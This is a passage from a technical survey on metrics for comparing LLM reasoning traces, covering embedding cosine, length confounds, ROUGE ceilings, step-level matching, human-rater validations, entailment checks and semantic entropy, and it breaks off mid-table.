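Centering can reverse a real effect. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people who saw an AI-generated idea wrote more similar stories than people who worked without AI. Liu and Shu embedded the 293 stories with their three encoders, and the AI-assisted stories were more alike by raw cosine under all three (0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations). After they centered the embeddings and rescaled each one to length 1, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike than the others (−0.23 to −0.39).

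The rescaling, called renormalization, causes the reversal. The AI-assisted stories lay close to the overall average, partly because they made up most of the collection. Subtracting the average left them with short vectors, and rescaling magnified the small differences between those vectors. The toy embeddings below show the same reversal. With twice as many AI-assisted stories as unassisted ones, their average is (10, 0, 0).

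| Stories | Embeddings | Cosine | Cosine after centering | Squared distance to group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | (10, −2, 3) and (10, −2, −3) | 0.84 | −0.38 | 9 |
| Unassisted | (10, 4, 4) and (10, 4, −4) | 0.76 | 0 | 16 |

The last column is the same before and after centering, because subtracting one vector from every embedding doesn't change the distances between them. Liu and Shu recommend measures of this kind, computed within groups of similar length. In a trace study, renormalization is risky whenever one group dominates the average. Same-answer pairs would dominate it in the flip-pair data, because they outnumber flip pairs about four to one.

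### Length or variety?

Truncating a comment removes both words and content, so the truncation test can't show which matters. Gao and colleagues separated the two by lengthening sentences up to tenfold, by repeating a sentence, adding the sentences that followed it, or adding random sentences from the same collection. For sentences from scientific abstracts encoded with bge-large, adding random sentences reduced the average cosine distance between texts about three times as much as repetition did. Adding the sentences that followed had an intermediate effect. The order of the three effects was the same with two other encoders.

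A simplified model shows why. Suppose that any two different sentences have cosine s and that the embedding of a text is the average of its sentence embeddings. If two texts each contain m sentences, all different, the dot product of the averages is s and each average has a squared length of (1 + (m − 1)s)/m. Their cosine is therefore

$$\cos = \frac{ms}{1+(m-1)s}$$

With s = 0.5, two single sentences have a cosine of 0.50 and two ten-sentence texts have a cosine of 0.91. If each text instead repeats one sentence ten times, its average embedding doesn't change, so the cosine stays at 0.50. Real encoders don't average exactly, and repetition brought the embeddings somewhat closer together in the experiment.

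Gao and colleagues conclude that the main cause is semantic shift, meaning changes of topic within a text, rather than length. They measure it by adding up the cosine distances between consecutive sentences and multiplying the sum by the average distance between all pairs of sentences. The sum grows with the number of sentences, so the measure partly depends on length. Their main comparison avoids this problem because all its texts contain ten sentences. Outside such experiments, texts rarely grow by exact repetition, so length and variety usually increase together.

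The distinction matters for reasoning traces because one trace may check the same calculation five times while another of equal length tries five methods. If Gao and colleagues are right, varied traces will look more alike than their content warrants, even when researchers match their lengths. Also matching the average distance between steps within each trace would help.

### How much of a trace the encoder reads

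Encoders ignore any text beyond their input limit. Sun and colleagues used MiniLM and LaBSE for single steps, and both have a limit of 256 tokens, or about 150 to 200 English words. *Computing Embeddings*, part of the documentation for the Sentence Transformers software library, confirms this limit for MiniLM, and the library's model card, *LaBSE*, confirms it for LaBSE.

With either encoder, the cosine similarity of two 1,000-token traces depends only on the first quarter of each. This part often restates the question and sets up the problem, so traces may score as similar even if their arguments diverge later. Sun and colleagues found that the end can be the most informative part. When traces in English and another language reached the same correct answer, the final English step matched the other trace less well than the middle steps did, by 0.042 on their step-level scale.

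The documented token limit may differ from the one in use. luciancap001 noticed that the MiniLM tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had a limit of 512. In *max model size / max seq length*, a discussion of all-mpnet-base-v2, a user reported a default of 512. A maintainer replied that the model was trained on texts of up to 384 tokens and recommended that limit. Researchers can check `max_seq_length` in the model they have loaded and should report how many of their traces exceed it.

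Raising the limit is not a simple fix. According to a reply in *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json*, a discussion of MiniLM, 256 tokens roughly matches the length of the training texts, and embedding models don't automatically generalize to longer ones. Encoders built for long inputs, such as the one Sun and colleagues used for whole traces, avoid truncation but still compress a long and varied text into one vector. A quick check is to embed the last 256 tokens of each trace separately. If the openings are much more alike than the endings, a score based on the openings overstates the similarity of the whole traces.

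### ROUGE and unequal lengths

ROUGE has no input limit, but its F1 score has a ceiling when one text is longer than the other. Two texts can't share more words than the shorter one contains. If the longer text has r times as many words, then

$$F_1 \le \frac{2}{1+r}$$

| Length ratio r | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.18 |

If a 540-word trace contains a 180-word trace word for word, the pair scores only 0.50. The longer trace might add a second argument or just restate the first one twice.

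When both texts grow together, ROUGE-1 tends to rise instead, because common words have more chances to match. If texts are made by picking at random from ten equally likely words, two one-word texts score 0.10 on average, two ten-word texts 0.50, and two 100-word texts 0.83, although the texts are meaningless. Real vocabularies are much larger, so the rise is slower, but a baseline for ROUGE-1 should still come from unrelated texts as long as the traces under study.

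*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how the ceiling can distort a whole line of research. The study re-examined methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Researchers need to know which answers are wrong to test these methods, and many had counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer was at least 0.3. When a model was asked the year *Pride and Prejudice* was written, it replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference was "1813". The answer has 12 words, the reference has one, and they share one word, so the F1 score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer counted as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, no answer longer than five words can pass. The wrong answer "23 episodes" does pass, because it scores 0.50 against the reference "24 episodes".

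The study tested Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions from real Google searches. When the prompt contained no example answers, ROUGE labelled 7.8 percent of Mistral's answers correct, while an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, labelled 39.0 percent correct. The table compares how well several detectors predicted each set of labels. The scores are AUROC, here the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer.

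| Detector | Based on | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | number of tokens | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | spread of the model's internal vectors | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | consistency of internal vectors across repeated answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | the model's uncertainty about its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | variation in meaning across repeated answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

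Answer length predicted the ROUGE labels better than any of the detectors. The labels mostly reflected length, so a method could score well just by detecting long answers. Semantic entropy ranked last under the ROUGE labels and first under the judge's labels. The study reports that perplexity's score fell by 45.9 percent, but it calculated this by dividing the drop by the lower score. As a share of the ROUGE score, the drop is 31 percent.

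Length was also somewhat informative, since wrong answers tended to be longer. With example answers in the prompt and labels from the judge, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral over three datasets, compared with 0.694 for Eigenscore and 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, average length scored 0.721, below both. Length therefore matched some of the complex detectors, but not the best. These comparisons depend on the judge's labels, which the researchers checked against human labels on only 200 answers, chosen because ROUGE and the judge disagreed about them.

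Reference answers in these datasets are often only a few words long, so the length ratios are extreme. Two traces from similar prompts will usually be much closer in length. But a model may well write ten times as much with thinking mode on as with it off, which would cap F1 at 0.18 regardless of the traces' content.

### A length-only placebo for reasoning traces

Liu and Shu's placebo needs little extra computation because it reuses a study's existing embeddings. Researchers can adapt it to reasoning traces, and to ROUGE as well as cosine similarity. For example, they might find that flip pairs are less similar than same-answer pairs and want to know how much of the gap comes from length.

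1. Measure every trace after any cleaning, such as removing stock phrases. For cosine, count tokens only up to the encoder's limit. For ROUGE, count all words.
2. Sort the traces into narrow length bands. In Liu and Shu's Reddit placebo, the upper edge of each band was about 1.4 times the lower edge.
3. Replace each trace in each pair with a random trace from the same band, whatever its answer or prompt. Draw from traces on the same question if there are enough, exclude the original pair, and don't use one trace for both places.
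4. Score the new pairs and compute the gap between the two groups again.
5. Repeat at least 50 times and compare the average placebo gap with the real one.

If the real gap were 0.033 and the placebo gap averaged 0.020, length would reproduce about 60 percent of it.

In the third step, drawing replacements from all questions is closest to Liu and Shu's procedure and needs no extra data, but it makes each pair two unrelated texts, and length may matter more or less for these than for two answers to one question. Drawing replacements from the same question avoids this problem but may require dozens of runs per question.

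If the placebo reproduces the whole gap, the similarity scores provide no evidence of a difference beyond length. The arguments may still differ, since a trace is sometimes longer because it includes an objection that the other omits. Matching the lengths then removes part of a real difference. If the placebo gap is close to zero, length doesn't explain the result, but a difference in shared scaffolding or vocabulary still could.

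Liu and Shu's fixed-content simulation is harder to adapt, because cutting a trace short usually removes its conclusion. Researchers could lengthen traces instead, for example by having a model restate each step in more words without adding claims. Readers would need to check that the longer version makes the same argument. If it does, any change in the score would show how much the metric responds to wordiness in those traces.

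## Comparisons with human readers: templates, paraphrase and step order

Controlled edits and length placebos don't show how often scores mislead researchers on traces that models write on their own. To find out, researchers have to compare the scores with human readers' judgments of whether the reasoning in such traces matches. Two studies from 2026 did this, but they asked their readers different questions.

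### Labelling solutions by approach

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked whether two correct solutions to a mathematics problem take the same approach. They count two approaches as different if the solutions use clearly different mathematical tools (such as algebra and geometry), set the problem up differently, or take a different viewpoint (such as coordinates instead of classical geometry). Differences in wording, notation or layout don't count. They call the variety of approaches among correct solutions "approach-level diversity".

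In one of their examples, the problem is to find the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides of 9, 12 and 15. All six solutions first use the angle bisector theorem to divide one side into 5 and 4, and all six end with 4√10. In between, four use a ready-made formula, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. The boundary between the first two methods is debatable, since textbooks often derive the formula from Stewart's theorem. Solutions that share an approach can also differ in their claims. Two of the four that use the formula place the triangle's right angle at the wrong corner, though they never use that claim.

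The human labels cover 80 pairs, four for each of 20 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Lee and colleagues picked problems for which they judged that two pairs shared an approach and two did not. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, labelled the pairs, with two working independently on each. The two annotators agreed on 64 pairs (80 percent), and the researchers decided the labels for the other 16.

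Two people guessing at random would agree on about half of such a balanced set, so 80 percent agreement is about three fifths of the way from chance to full agreement. Agreement was 91 percent on intermediate algebra but only 67 percent on geometry and on counting and probability, about a third of the way from chance to full agreement. So for some kinds of problem, a metric that disagrees with the labels may be no worse than a second human reader.

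### Shared scaffolding

Lee and colleagues compared the labels with two scores, one based on shared pairs of adjacent words and the other on cosine similarity under the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Both scores sometimes ranked pairs in the wrong order. For one problem, two solutions that both relied on a discriminant scored as less similar than two that used different methods but similar notation.

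They suspected that shared scaffolding was partly responsible, and measured it by word overlap. Let p(w) be the share of a problem's n correct solutions that contain the word w. A solution's score is the average of p(w) over its words, and the problem's score is the average over its solutions:

$$\text{scaffolding} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{w \in T_i} p(w)$$

where T_i is the list of words in solution i. With four solutions, a word that occurs in all of them counts as 1, and a word that occurs in only one counts as 0.25. The median over the problems was 61.2 percent. When Lee and colleagues split the problems at the median, both scores were much worse at separating same-approach from different-approach pairs in the half with more overlap.

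We would expect this if scaffolding makes the scores less sensitive to the choice of approach. Suppose two solutions of equal length share 60 percent of their words because any solution to the problem would contain them. Their ROUGE-1 score is then at least 0.60, and the choice of approach can affect only the remaining 0.40.

The 61.2 percent figure probably overstates the amount of scaffolding, though. It includes words such as "the" and symbols such as "=", which would also occur in solutions to other problems. It also rises when most solutions to a problem take the same approach and so share its wording. Each half of the split contains only about ten problems. The metrics did worse where solutions overlapped more, but the test doesn't fully isolate scaffolding as the reason.

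A prompt can also impose a template on every trace. Sun and colleagues, who compared traces in seven languages, told all their models to write numbered steps and end with a line in a fixed format. For StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, they also told the models to identify the implicit sub-questions, establish the facts for each, and combine them into a conclusion. Traces that follow this outline will have a similar structure because of the prompt. Whole-trace similarity averaged 0.813 on StrategyQA, higher than on the other two benchmarks. The more detailed template could partly explain the difference, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

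They estimate the floor in their step-level score from traces that answer different questions under the same instructions, which removes some of the effect. Their whole-trace score has no such correction. Researchers who report whole-trace similarity can make a similar comparison by scoring traces for unrelated questions that use the same prompt template.

### Rewording a solution

Lee and colleagues also tested how the metrics respond to paraphrase by rewriting solutions at two levels. The lighter rewrite changed local wording and notation, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. The heavier one also changed the presentation, for example from detailed to compact. They made three rewrites of each solution and compared the rewritten same-approach pairs with the original different-approach pairs.

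Even the lighter rewrites pushed same-approach pairs further apart than pairs with different approaches, by both word overlap and cosine. The heavier rewrites added little more distance. An ordinary change of wording can therefore affect both metrics more than a change of approach does. Since only the same-approach pairs were rewritten, the test doesn't show how often natural pairs end up in the wrong order.

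*Evolving Language Models without Labels* reports a test that seems to show the opposite. Its training method rewarded models for solutions whose embeddings differed from those of other solutions to the same question, so it mattered whether rephrasing alone could earn the reward. In the test, a language model reworded 300 solutions to competition problems while keeping every step. The reworded solutions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.834 with their originals, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same question. The paper concludes that rewording changes a solution's embedding only marginally.

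Those numbers can also be read less favourably. Rewording alone lowered the cosine from 1 to 0.834, a drop of 0.166, which is about half the 0.319 drop from switching to a different solution.

The two tests also compare different things. A reworded copy keeps all the steps and numbers of its original, whereas two solutions that a model writes independently can share an approach but differ in their intermediate algebra. Lee and colleagues reworded pairs of such independent solutions, which were already some distance apart. An encoder can therefore match a reworded copy to its original but fail to match two independent solutions that use the same method. Most comparisons of natural traces depend on the second kind of match.

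### Coarse and fine differences

To test the metrics on more data, Lee and colleagues used a language model to sort solutions by approach, after finding that it agreed with the human labels on 85 percent of pairs. They then built pairs of sets, each containing four solutions to the same problem. One set in each pair had one more approach than the other, and they recorded how often each metric gave that set the higher diversity score.

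The metrics were good at telling a set with one approach from a set with two, but much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. The pattern held for solutions from three models, for several other encoders, and for a harder collection of problems. Lee and colleagues conclude that the metrics detect only coarse differences.

However, part of the decline comes from the design of the test. Most metrics average the distances between all pairs in a set, and a set of four solutions has six pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs combine different approaches, given that the researchers spread the solutions as evenly as possible.

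| Comparison | Different-approach pairs in the less varied set | In the more varied set | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approach against two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |
| Two against three | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 |
| Three against four | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 |

The finer comparisons thus contain only a quarter of the signal. Suppose a metric ranks a different-approach pair above a same-approach pair 70 percent of the time, and its errors are independent and normally distributed. It would identify the right set about 80 percent of the time in the first comparison and about 58 percent in the other two. A metric that is equally noisy in all three comparisons would therefore show the same kind of decline. The result is still a problem for anyone who uses these metrics to count approaches, but it doesn't show that the metrics respond to something other than approach once several approaches are present.

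The validation in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* looks much better because it tests a coarse contrast rather than a fine one. Its LLM judge agreed with the cosine ranking 83.9 percent of the time on pairs drawn only from the top and bottom thirds of the similarity scores.

To see how much this can matter, suppose half of all pairs share an approach and the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. If the score, split at the median, agrees with the judge on 84 percent of pairs in the outer thirds, it will agree on only about 59 percent in the middle third. Both studies can therefore be right, because cosine similarity can separate very similar solutions from very dissimilar ones and still be of little use for the pairs in between.

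The validation results also differ between high and low scores.

| Cosine similarity | Judged the same approach | Judged different |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | 77.2% | 22.8% |
| Bottom third | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The study takes the 90.6 percent to mean that the embedding rarely makes distinct solutions look similar, but that conclusion depends on the share of *different* pairs that score high. The overall agreement rate implies equal numbers of pairs from the top and bottom thirds, so about 20 percent of the pairs judged different had high scores (22.8 out of 113.4, taking 100 pairs from each third).

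By the same calculation, a high score was 4.4 times as likely for a pair judged the same as for a pair judged different, and a low score was 7.4 times as likely for a pair judged different as for a pair judged the same. High similarity is therefore the weaker evidence, and researchers rely on it when they conclude that reasoning stayed the same. These ratios are for high and low scores, so a score near the middle would be weaker evidence in either direction.

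Agreement was highest on the longest solutions, at 92.2 percent for questions with solutions above 6,000 tokens compared with 75.0 percent for those under 3,000. This is some evidence against the worry that an encoder represents all long traces similarly. But agreement didn't rise steadily with length. It fell to 79.5 percent for solutions between 4,500 and 6,000 tokens, and each of the four length groups contained only 12 to 20 questions.

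### Rewarding varied text

If a metric measured variety of approach, training a model to score higher on it should make the model use more approaches. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems tends to make a model's solutions more alike, and several training methods try to prevent this by rewarding diversity. Lee and colleagues examined one of them, DIVER, which can reward textual diversity as measured by BLEU, a score that counts shared word sequences.

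Average textual diversity depends on how much solutions with the same approach differ, how much solutions with different approaches differ, and how common each kind of pair is. Let α be the share of same-approach pairs, and let μ_same and μ_diff be the mean distances within the two kinds. Then

$$\text{TD} = \alpha\,\mu_{\text{same}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{diff}}$$

and the change between two points in training is

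$$\Delta\text{TD} = \bar\alpha\,\Delta\mu_{\text{same}} + (1-\bar\alpha)\,\Delta\mu_{\text{diff}} + \Delta\alpha\,(\bar\mu_{\text{same}} - \bar\mu_{\text{diff}})$$

where a bar marks the average of the two points. Between steps 25 and 100 of training, textual diversity rose, and 80.6 percent of the gain came from the first term, the greater variation among solutions with the same approach. The model was mostly finding more ways to write up the same methods.

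This percentage depends partly on how many pairs share an approach, because the first term is weighted by their share. If 80 percent of pairs shared an approach and every pair became equally more varied, the first term would account for 80 percent of the gain. The figure is therefore good evidence that little of the gain came from new approaches, but not that same-approach pairs changed more than the others. A separate analysis of DIVER's other reward, which counts distinct equations, supports the second claim, since equation diversity rose sharply in sets of solutions with one approach and stayed fairly stable in sets with two.

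Lee and colleagues also counted the approaches directly. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model used an average of 2.30 approaches in 16 correct solutions. The average fell to 1.71 after ordinary reinforcement learning and to 1.61 with the textual-diversity reward (both over three training runs). Given the variation between runs, the last two figures are too close to show that the reward reduced variety further. The reward clearly did not preserve the original variety, although the score it targeted went up.

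### Matching steps and their order

Step-level similarity avoids compressing a whole trace into one vector. Sun and colleagues computed it for six models that answered the same questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. Their program matches the sentences within each pair of steps before it matches the steps.

A step can match any step in the other trace, so this score ignores order. Sun and colleagues measure order separately with a version of Kendall's τ. For every two steps in one trace, the program checks whether their matches in the other trace come in the same order, in reverse order, or at the same step (a tie):

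$$\tau = \frac{\text{same order} - \text{reversed}}{\text{same order} + \text{reversed} + \text{tied}}$$

If steps 1, 2 and 3 match steps 1, 3 and 2, two of the three pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so τ is 1/3. Because a step may resemble several others, the program spreads each match over all candidates in proportion to the cube of their similarity, so that the strongest match dominates. It then averages the results from both directions.

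Sun and colleagues checked the scores on one question, whether Aristotle could have used a laptop. They compared an English trace with altered versions of its Chinese translation.

| Chinese version | Whole-trace similarity | Step-level similarity | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 0.851 | 0.827 | 0.960 |
| Steps in reverse order | 0.834 | 0.857 | −0.964 |
| One step left out | 0.848 | 0.746 | 0.884 |
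| Steps merged | 0.826 | 0.723 | 0.891 |
| Dates replaced by general claims | 0.779 | 0.366 | 0.643 |
| Unrelated trace | 0.346 | 0.035 | 0.495 |

Whole-trace similarity fell by only 0.003 when a step was missing and by 0.017 when the whole trace was reversed. The step-level and order scores detected these changes. But merging steps, which preserves their content, lowered the step-level score more than leaving one out. The order score is also hard to interpret when little of the content matches, since an unrelated trace scored 0.495.

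On the benchmarks, Sun and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers were correct. For each combination of model, benchmark and language pair, they then selected the quarter of trace pairs with the highest whole-trace similarity. Between 52.1 and 67.3 percent of these were outside the top quarter for step-level similarity. The figure would be 75 percent if the two scores were unrelated, so whole-trace similarity carries some information about how well the steps match, but not much. On average, 12.4 percent of the selected pairs were in the bottom quarter for step-level similarity, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

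When Sun and colleagues used the same encoder for both scores on one model's traces, 50 to 61 percent of the pairs still fell outside the top quarter, so differences between the encoders don't explain this mismatch. The step-level score also uses embeddings, but its unit of comparison and its matching change the ranking. A poor result for whole-trace cosine therefore doesn't mean that every embedding-based score would do poorly.

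Translation does not explain the mismatch between whole-trace and step-level similarity. In the control that compared answers to an English question with answers to its English paraphrase, 41.2 to 60.0 percent of the pairs with the highest whole-trace similarity were outside the top quarter for step-level similarity. Across languages in the same run, the range was 50.5 to 64.6 percent. The control is small, with 41 to 68 questions for each combination of model and benchmark, but it suggests that the problem also affects researchers who compare traces in a single language.

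### What the bilingual readers rated

A mismatch between two scores doesn't show which is better. Sun and colleagues therefore asked bilingual volunteers to compare the reasoning in 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs of traces by Claude Opus 4.6, all with correct answers. Without seeing any scores, the volunteers rated the reasoning in each pair as the same, partially different or substantially different. The researchers chose pairs from every combination of low, middle and high whole-trace and step-level similarity, so that both scores could be tested fairly against the ratings.

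| Rank correlation with rated sameness | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level similarity | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Order | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Whole-trace similarity | −0.07 | 0.03 |

The readers' ratings correlated with the step-level score but had almost no relation to the whole-trace score. The difference between the two correlations was statistically significant in both studies (p = 0.007). The readers also recorded the kind of difference they saw. Among English–Chinese pairs with low step-level similarity, they marked missing content in 48 percent, a different division into steps in 30 percent, and different wording in only 11 percent, so the step-level score evidently reflected more than wording.

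A correlation of 0.44 means the score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranked ratings. Some of the rest comes from disagreement between readers. When Sun and colleagues corrected for this disagreement, the correlations rose to 0.47 for English–Chinese and 0.49 for English–Spanish, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The instructions may also have favoured the step-level score. They told readers to choose "partially different" if a step in one trace was missing from the other or merged with another step, and "substantially different" if the core steps came in a different logical order. The step-level and order scores also depend on these features. Readers who used the definition of Lee and colleagues would probably have called many such pairs the same, because merging two steps doesn't change the approach. The ratings are evidence that the step-level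 score measures whether two traces contain the same steps, but weaker evidence that it measures whether they make the same argument.

In one of the printed examples, the task is to find the original pressure of a gas before compression. A Hindi and a Russian trace both add the lost volume to the final one, apply Boyle's law, convert the units and round the result, but the Russian trace lists the given data first. Their step-level similarity is only 0.269, on a scale where 0 is the average for sentences about different questions, yet a physics teacher would surely say that the two solutions use the same method. A low step-level score can therefore reflect a difference in presentation. Traces that differ in content can also get a high whole-trace score.

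Sun and colleagues make a similar point, describing a low score as divergence rather than failure. They also tested whether low similarity signals error, using English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs whose answers matched. The 225 pairs that shared a wrong answer had lower step-level similarity than the 11,176 that shared the right one, but whole-trace similarity was about equal. Most of the step-level difference disappeared when they compared questions of equal difficulty. Low step-level similarity is mainly a sign of hard questions, on which models also make more mistakes.

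### Reasoning Path Divergence

Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, also compare solutions by their steps, but they first have a language model summarize each solution as a short list. Their metric, RPD, takes the shorter list and finds the closest step in the longer list for each of its m steps. The result is the average distance to those closest steps:

$$\text{RPD}(A, B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{j}\big(1 - \cos(a_i, b_j)\big)$$

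Here a_i and b_j are the embeddings of the step summaries. The summaries should remove much of the wording and low-level calculation that affects a whole-text embedding. Matching only from the shorter list to the longer one keeps the distance small when one solution is a more detailed version of the other. But it also makes RPD zero when the longer solution contains every step of the shorter one plus a final step that overturns the result. The two-way matching of Sun and colleagues would detect the extra step, but it would also penalize harmless detail.

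Ju and colleagues tested RPD on 100 problems with at least ten solutions each. Each method picked the two solutions it rated most different, and a language model then judged whether they used different strategies.

| Method of choosing the pair | Judged different |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27% |
| Embeddings of the full solutions | 40% |
| Language model choosing from summaries | 44% |
| Embeddings of the summaries | 48% |
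| RPD | 53% |

RPD improved on full-text embeddings by 13 points. Summarizing the solutions before embedding them accounted for 8 of those points, and matching steps accounted for the other 5. With 100 problems, that 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The results also depend on what the judge counts as a different strategy. In an earlier check of the larger pool from which the 100 problems came, a language model classified 58 percent of problems as having solutions that all followed essentially one strategy. By that standard, even a perfect metric could select a pair with different strategies in only about 42 percent of problems, but RPD apparently did so in 53 percent. The two checks probably used different criteria.

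Lee and colleagues also tested RPD, which had the same difficulty with fine contrasts as the other metrics. On individual pairs, it was no better than counting shared pairs of adjacent words, while whole-text cosine did worst for all three models. These results are compatible with those of Ju and colleagues, who compared RPD with embeddings but not with word overlap. Word overlap may do relatively well in mathematics because different methods use different terms, such as "Stewart's theorem" or "cosine". It would not have this advantage when two traces use the same terms to reach opposite conclusions.

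Comparing steps is therefore not enough by itself. Whether it helps depends on how the program finds and matches the steps, and on whether "same reasoning" means the same steps or the same overall approach.

### Small annotation samples

The human evidence in these studies consists of 80 pairs of mathematics solutions and 120 pairs of multilingual traces. If the 80 pairs were independent, an agreement rate of 80 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70 to 87 percent. The actual uncertainty is somewhat greater because each problem supplied four pairs, and pairs from the same problem tend to be similarly easy or hard. The 67 percent figure for geometry is based on even fewer pairs.

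The correlations are also imprecise. For English–Spanish pairs, the intervals run from 0.23 to 0.62 for step-level similarity and from −0.21 to 0.26 for whole-trace similarity, so there could still be a modest positive relation between whole-trace similarity and the ratings. The data support the narrower conclusion that step-level similarity follows the ratings more closely, because the researchers tested that difference directly.

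Agreement between readers limits what any metric can achieve. On Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, the English–Chinese readers scored 0.41 and the English–Spanish readers 0.58. More ratings per pair would reduce the noise from reader disagreement, and more pairs would narrow the confidence intervals. Estimating a rate near 80 percent to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 independent pairs, which is feasible for short traces but requires a lot of reading for long ones.

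Lee and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both had people read only pairs with two correct answers. We therefore can't tell from their ratings how well any of these scores separates the arguments in a flip pair, the case that matters most for claims about changed answers. Larger samples of the same kind wouldn't fix this. The multilingual ratings also cover only one model, and both language pairs include English.

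## Entailment checks

The two traces in a flip pair can share most of their wording and still disagree on the point that decides the answer. Entailment checks are meant to catch such disagreements by labelling the logical relation between two texts instead of scoring their similarity.

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. They contradict each other if they can't both be true. The pair is neutral if the first text leaves open whether the second is true. "Alice sold four apples" entails "Alice sold some fruit", contradicts "Alice sold nothing", and is neutral towards "Alice sold some pears". Entailment has a direction, since Alice could sell fruit without selling four apples.

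Researchers usually assign these labels with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a language model trained on human-labelled sentence pairs. The classifier reads both texts together and gives a probability for each of the three labels. Unlike an encoder, it can compare a "not" in one text directly with the claim it negates in the other.

### The two-way test

In the two-way test, two texts are equivalent only if each entails the other. The table shows the results of applying the test by hand to the example traces, taking the question as known.

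| Pair | First to second | Second to first | Equivalent? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | contradiction | contradiction | no | 0.91 |
| A and C | entailment | entailment, or neutral on a strict reading | yes, or no on a strict reading | 0.21 |
| B and C | contradiction | contradiction | no | 0.21 |

A and B contradict each other because a source can't be both reliable and unreliable, and the answer can't be both 1930 and 1932. The "not" in B is enough to make them contradictory, no matter how much else the traces share.

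A and C are harder to compare because A entails C, but C may not entail A. The writer of C says only that they trust the document, which could still be unreliable, and never states that the answer is 1930. Most readers would infer that the document is reliable and the answer is 1930, but a strict checker would label the step from C to A neutral and classify the two texts as different. Even so, the labels would place C closer to A than B is, whereas word overlap ranks B closer.

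Comparing the traces claim by claim distinguishes two cases that ROUGE-1 scored nearly the same. The variant of A that changes only the final year contradicts A on one claim, the answer, while B contradicts A on two, the answer and the judgement of the source. But a person assigned these labels, and a classifier may assign different ones.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used the two-way test to measure how uncertain a model is about its answer. A model can word one answer in many ways, so variety in wording is a poor sign of uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues therefore sample several answers to a question, group those that entail each other, and add up the probabilities within each group. If p(c) is the total probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

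$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

In their example, a model gives the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which reduces the entropy to 0.33. If the classifier failed to match "Paris" with "It's Paris", the entropy would return to 0.94, so the measure depends heavily on correct grouping.

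The program attaches the question to each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a claim. It then compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. This shortcut assumes that if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z. Real classifiers don't guarantee this, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two datasets, and the classifier was right on about 93 percent of one set and 95 percent of the other. When they made the sampling so random that many answers were nonsense, its accuracy on 100 cases was only 61 percent.

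*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between runs. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The advantage may not extend to every kind of error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, on three small open models. Their association with hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

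Neither result directly validates the grouping. If a model repeats the same wrong answer every time, a perfect grouping gives an entropy of zero and the error goes unnoticed. Comparing the groups with ones that people make would test the grouping directly.

### Comparisons with human groupings

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, using 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one annotator grouped the answers by meaning. The researchers then grouped the same answers with the two-way test, using either an NLI classifier or GPT-4o-mini to assign the labels. They also clustered the answers' embeddings from the encoder bge-base, with a radius that limits how far apart neighbouring answers in a cluster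 can be.

The table compares the results with the annotator's groups. The Fowlkes–Mallows index (FMI) combines precision and recall for the pairs that a method groups together. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much information one grouping gives about the other. Pair agreement is the share of pairs on which the method and the annotator agree. The first three columns of scores cover questions whose answers had several meanings, and the last covers questions whose answers all meant the same thing.

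| Method | FMI | NMI | Pair agreement | Pair agreement, one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way test, LLM | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
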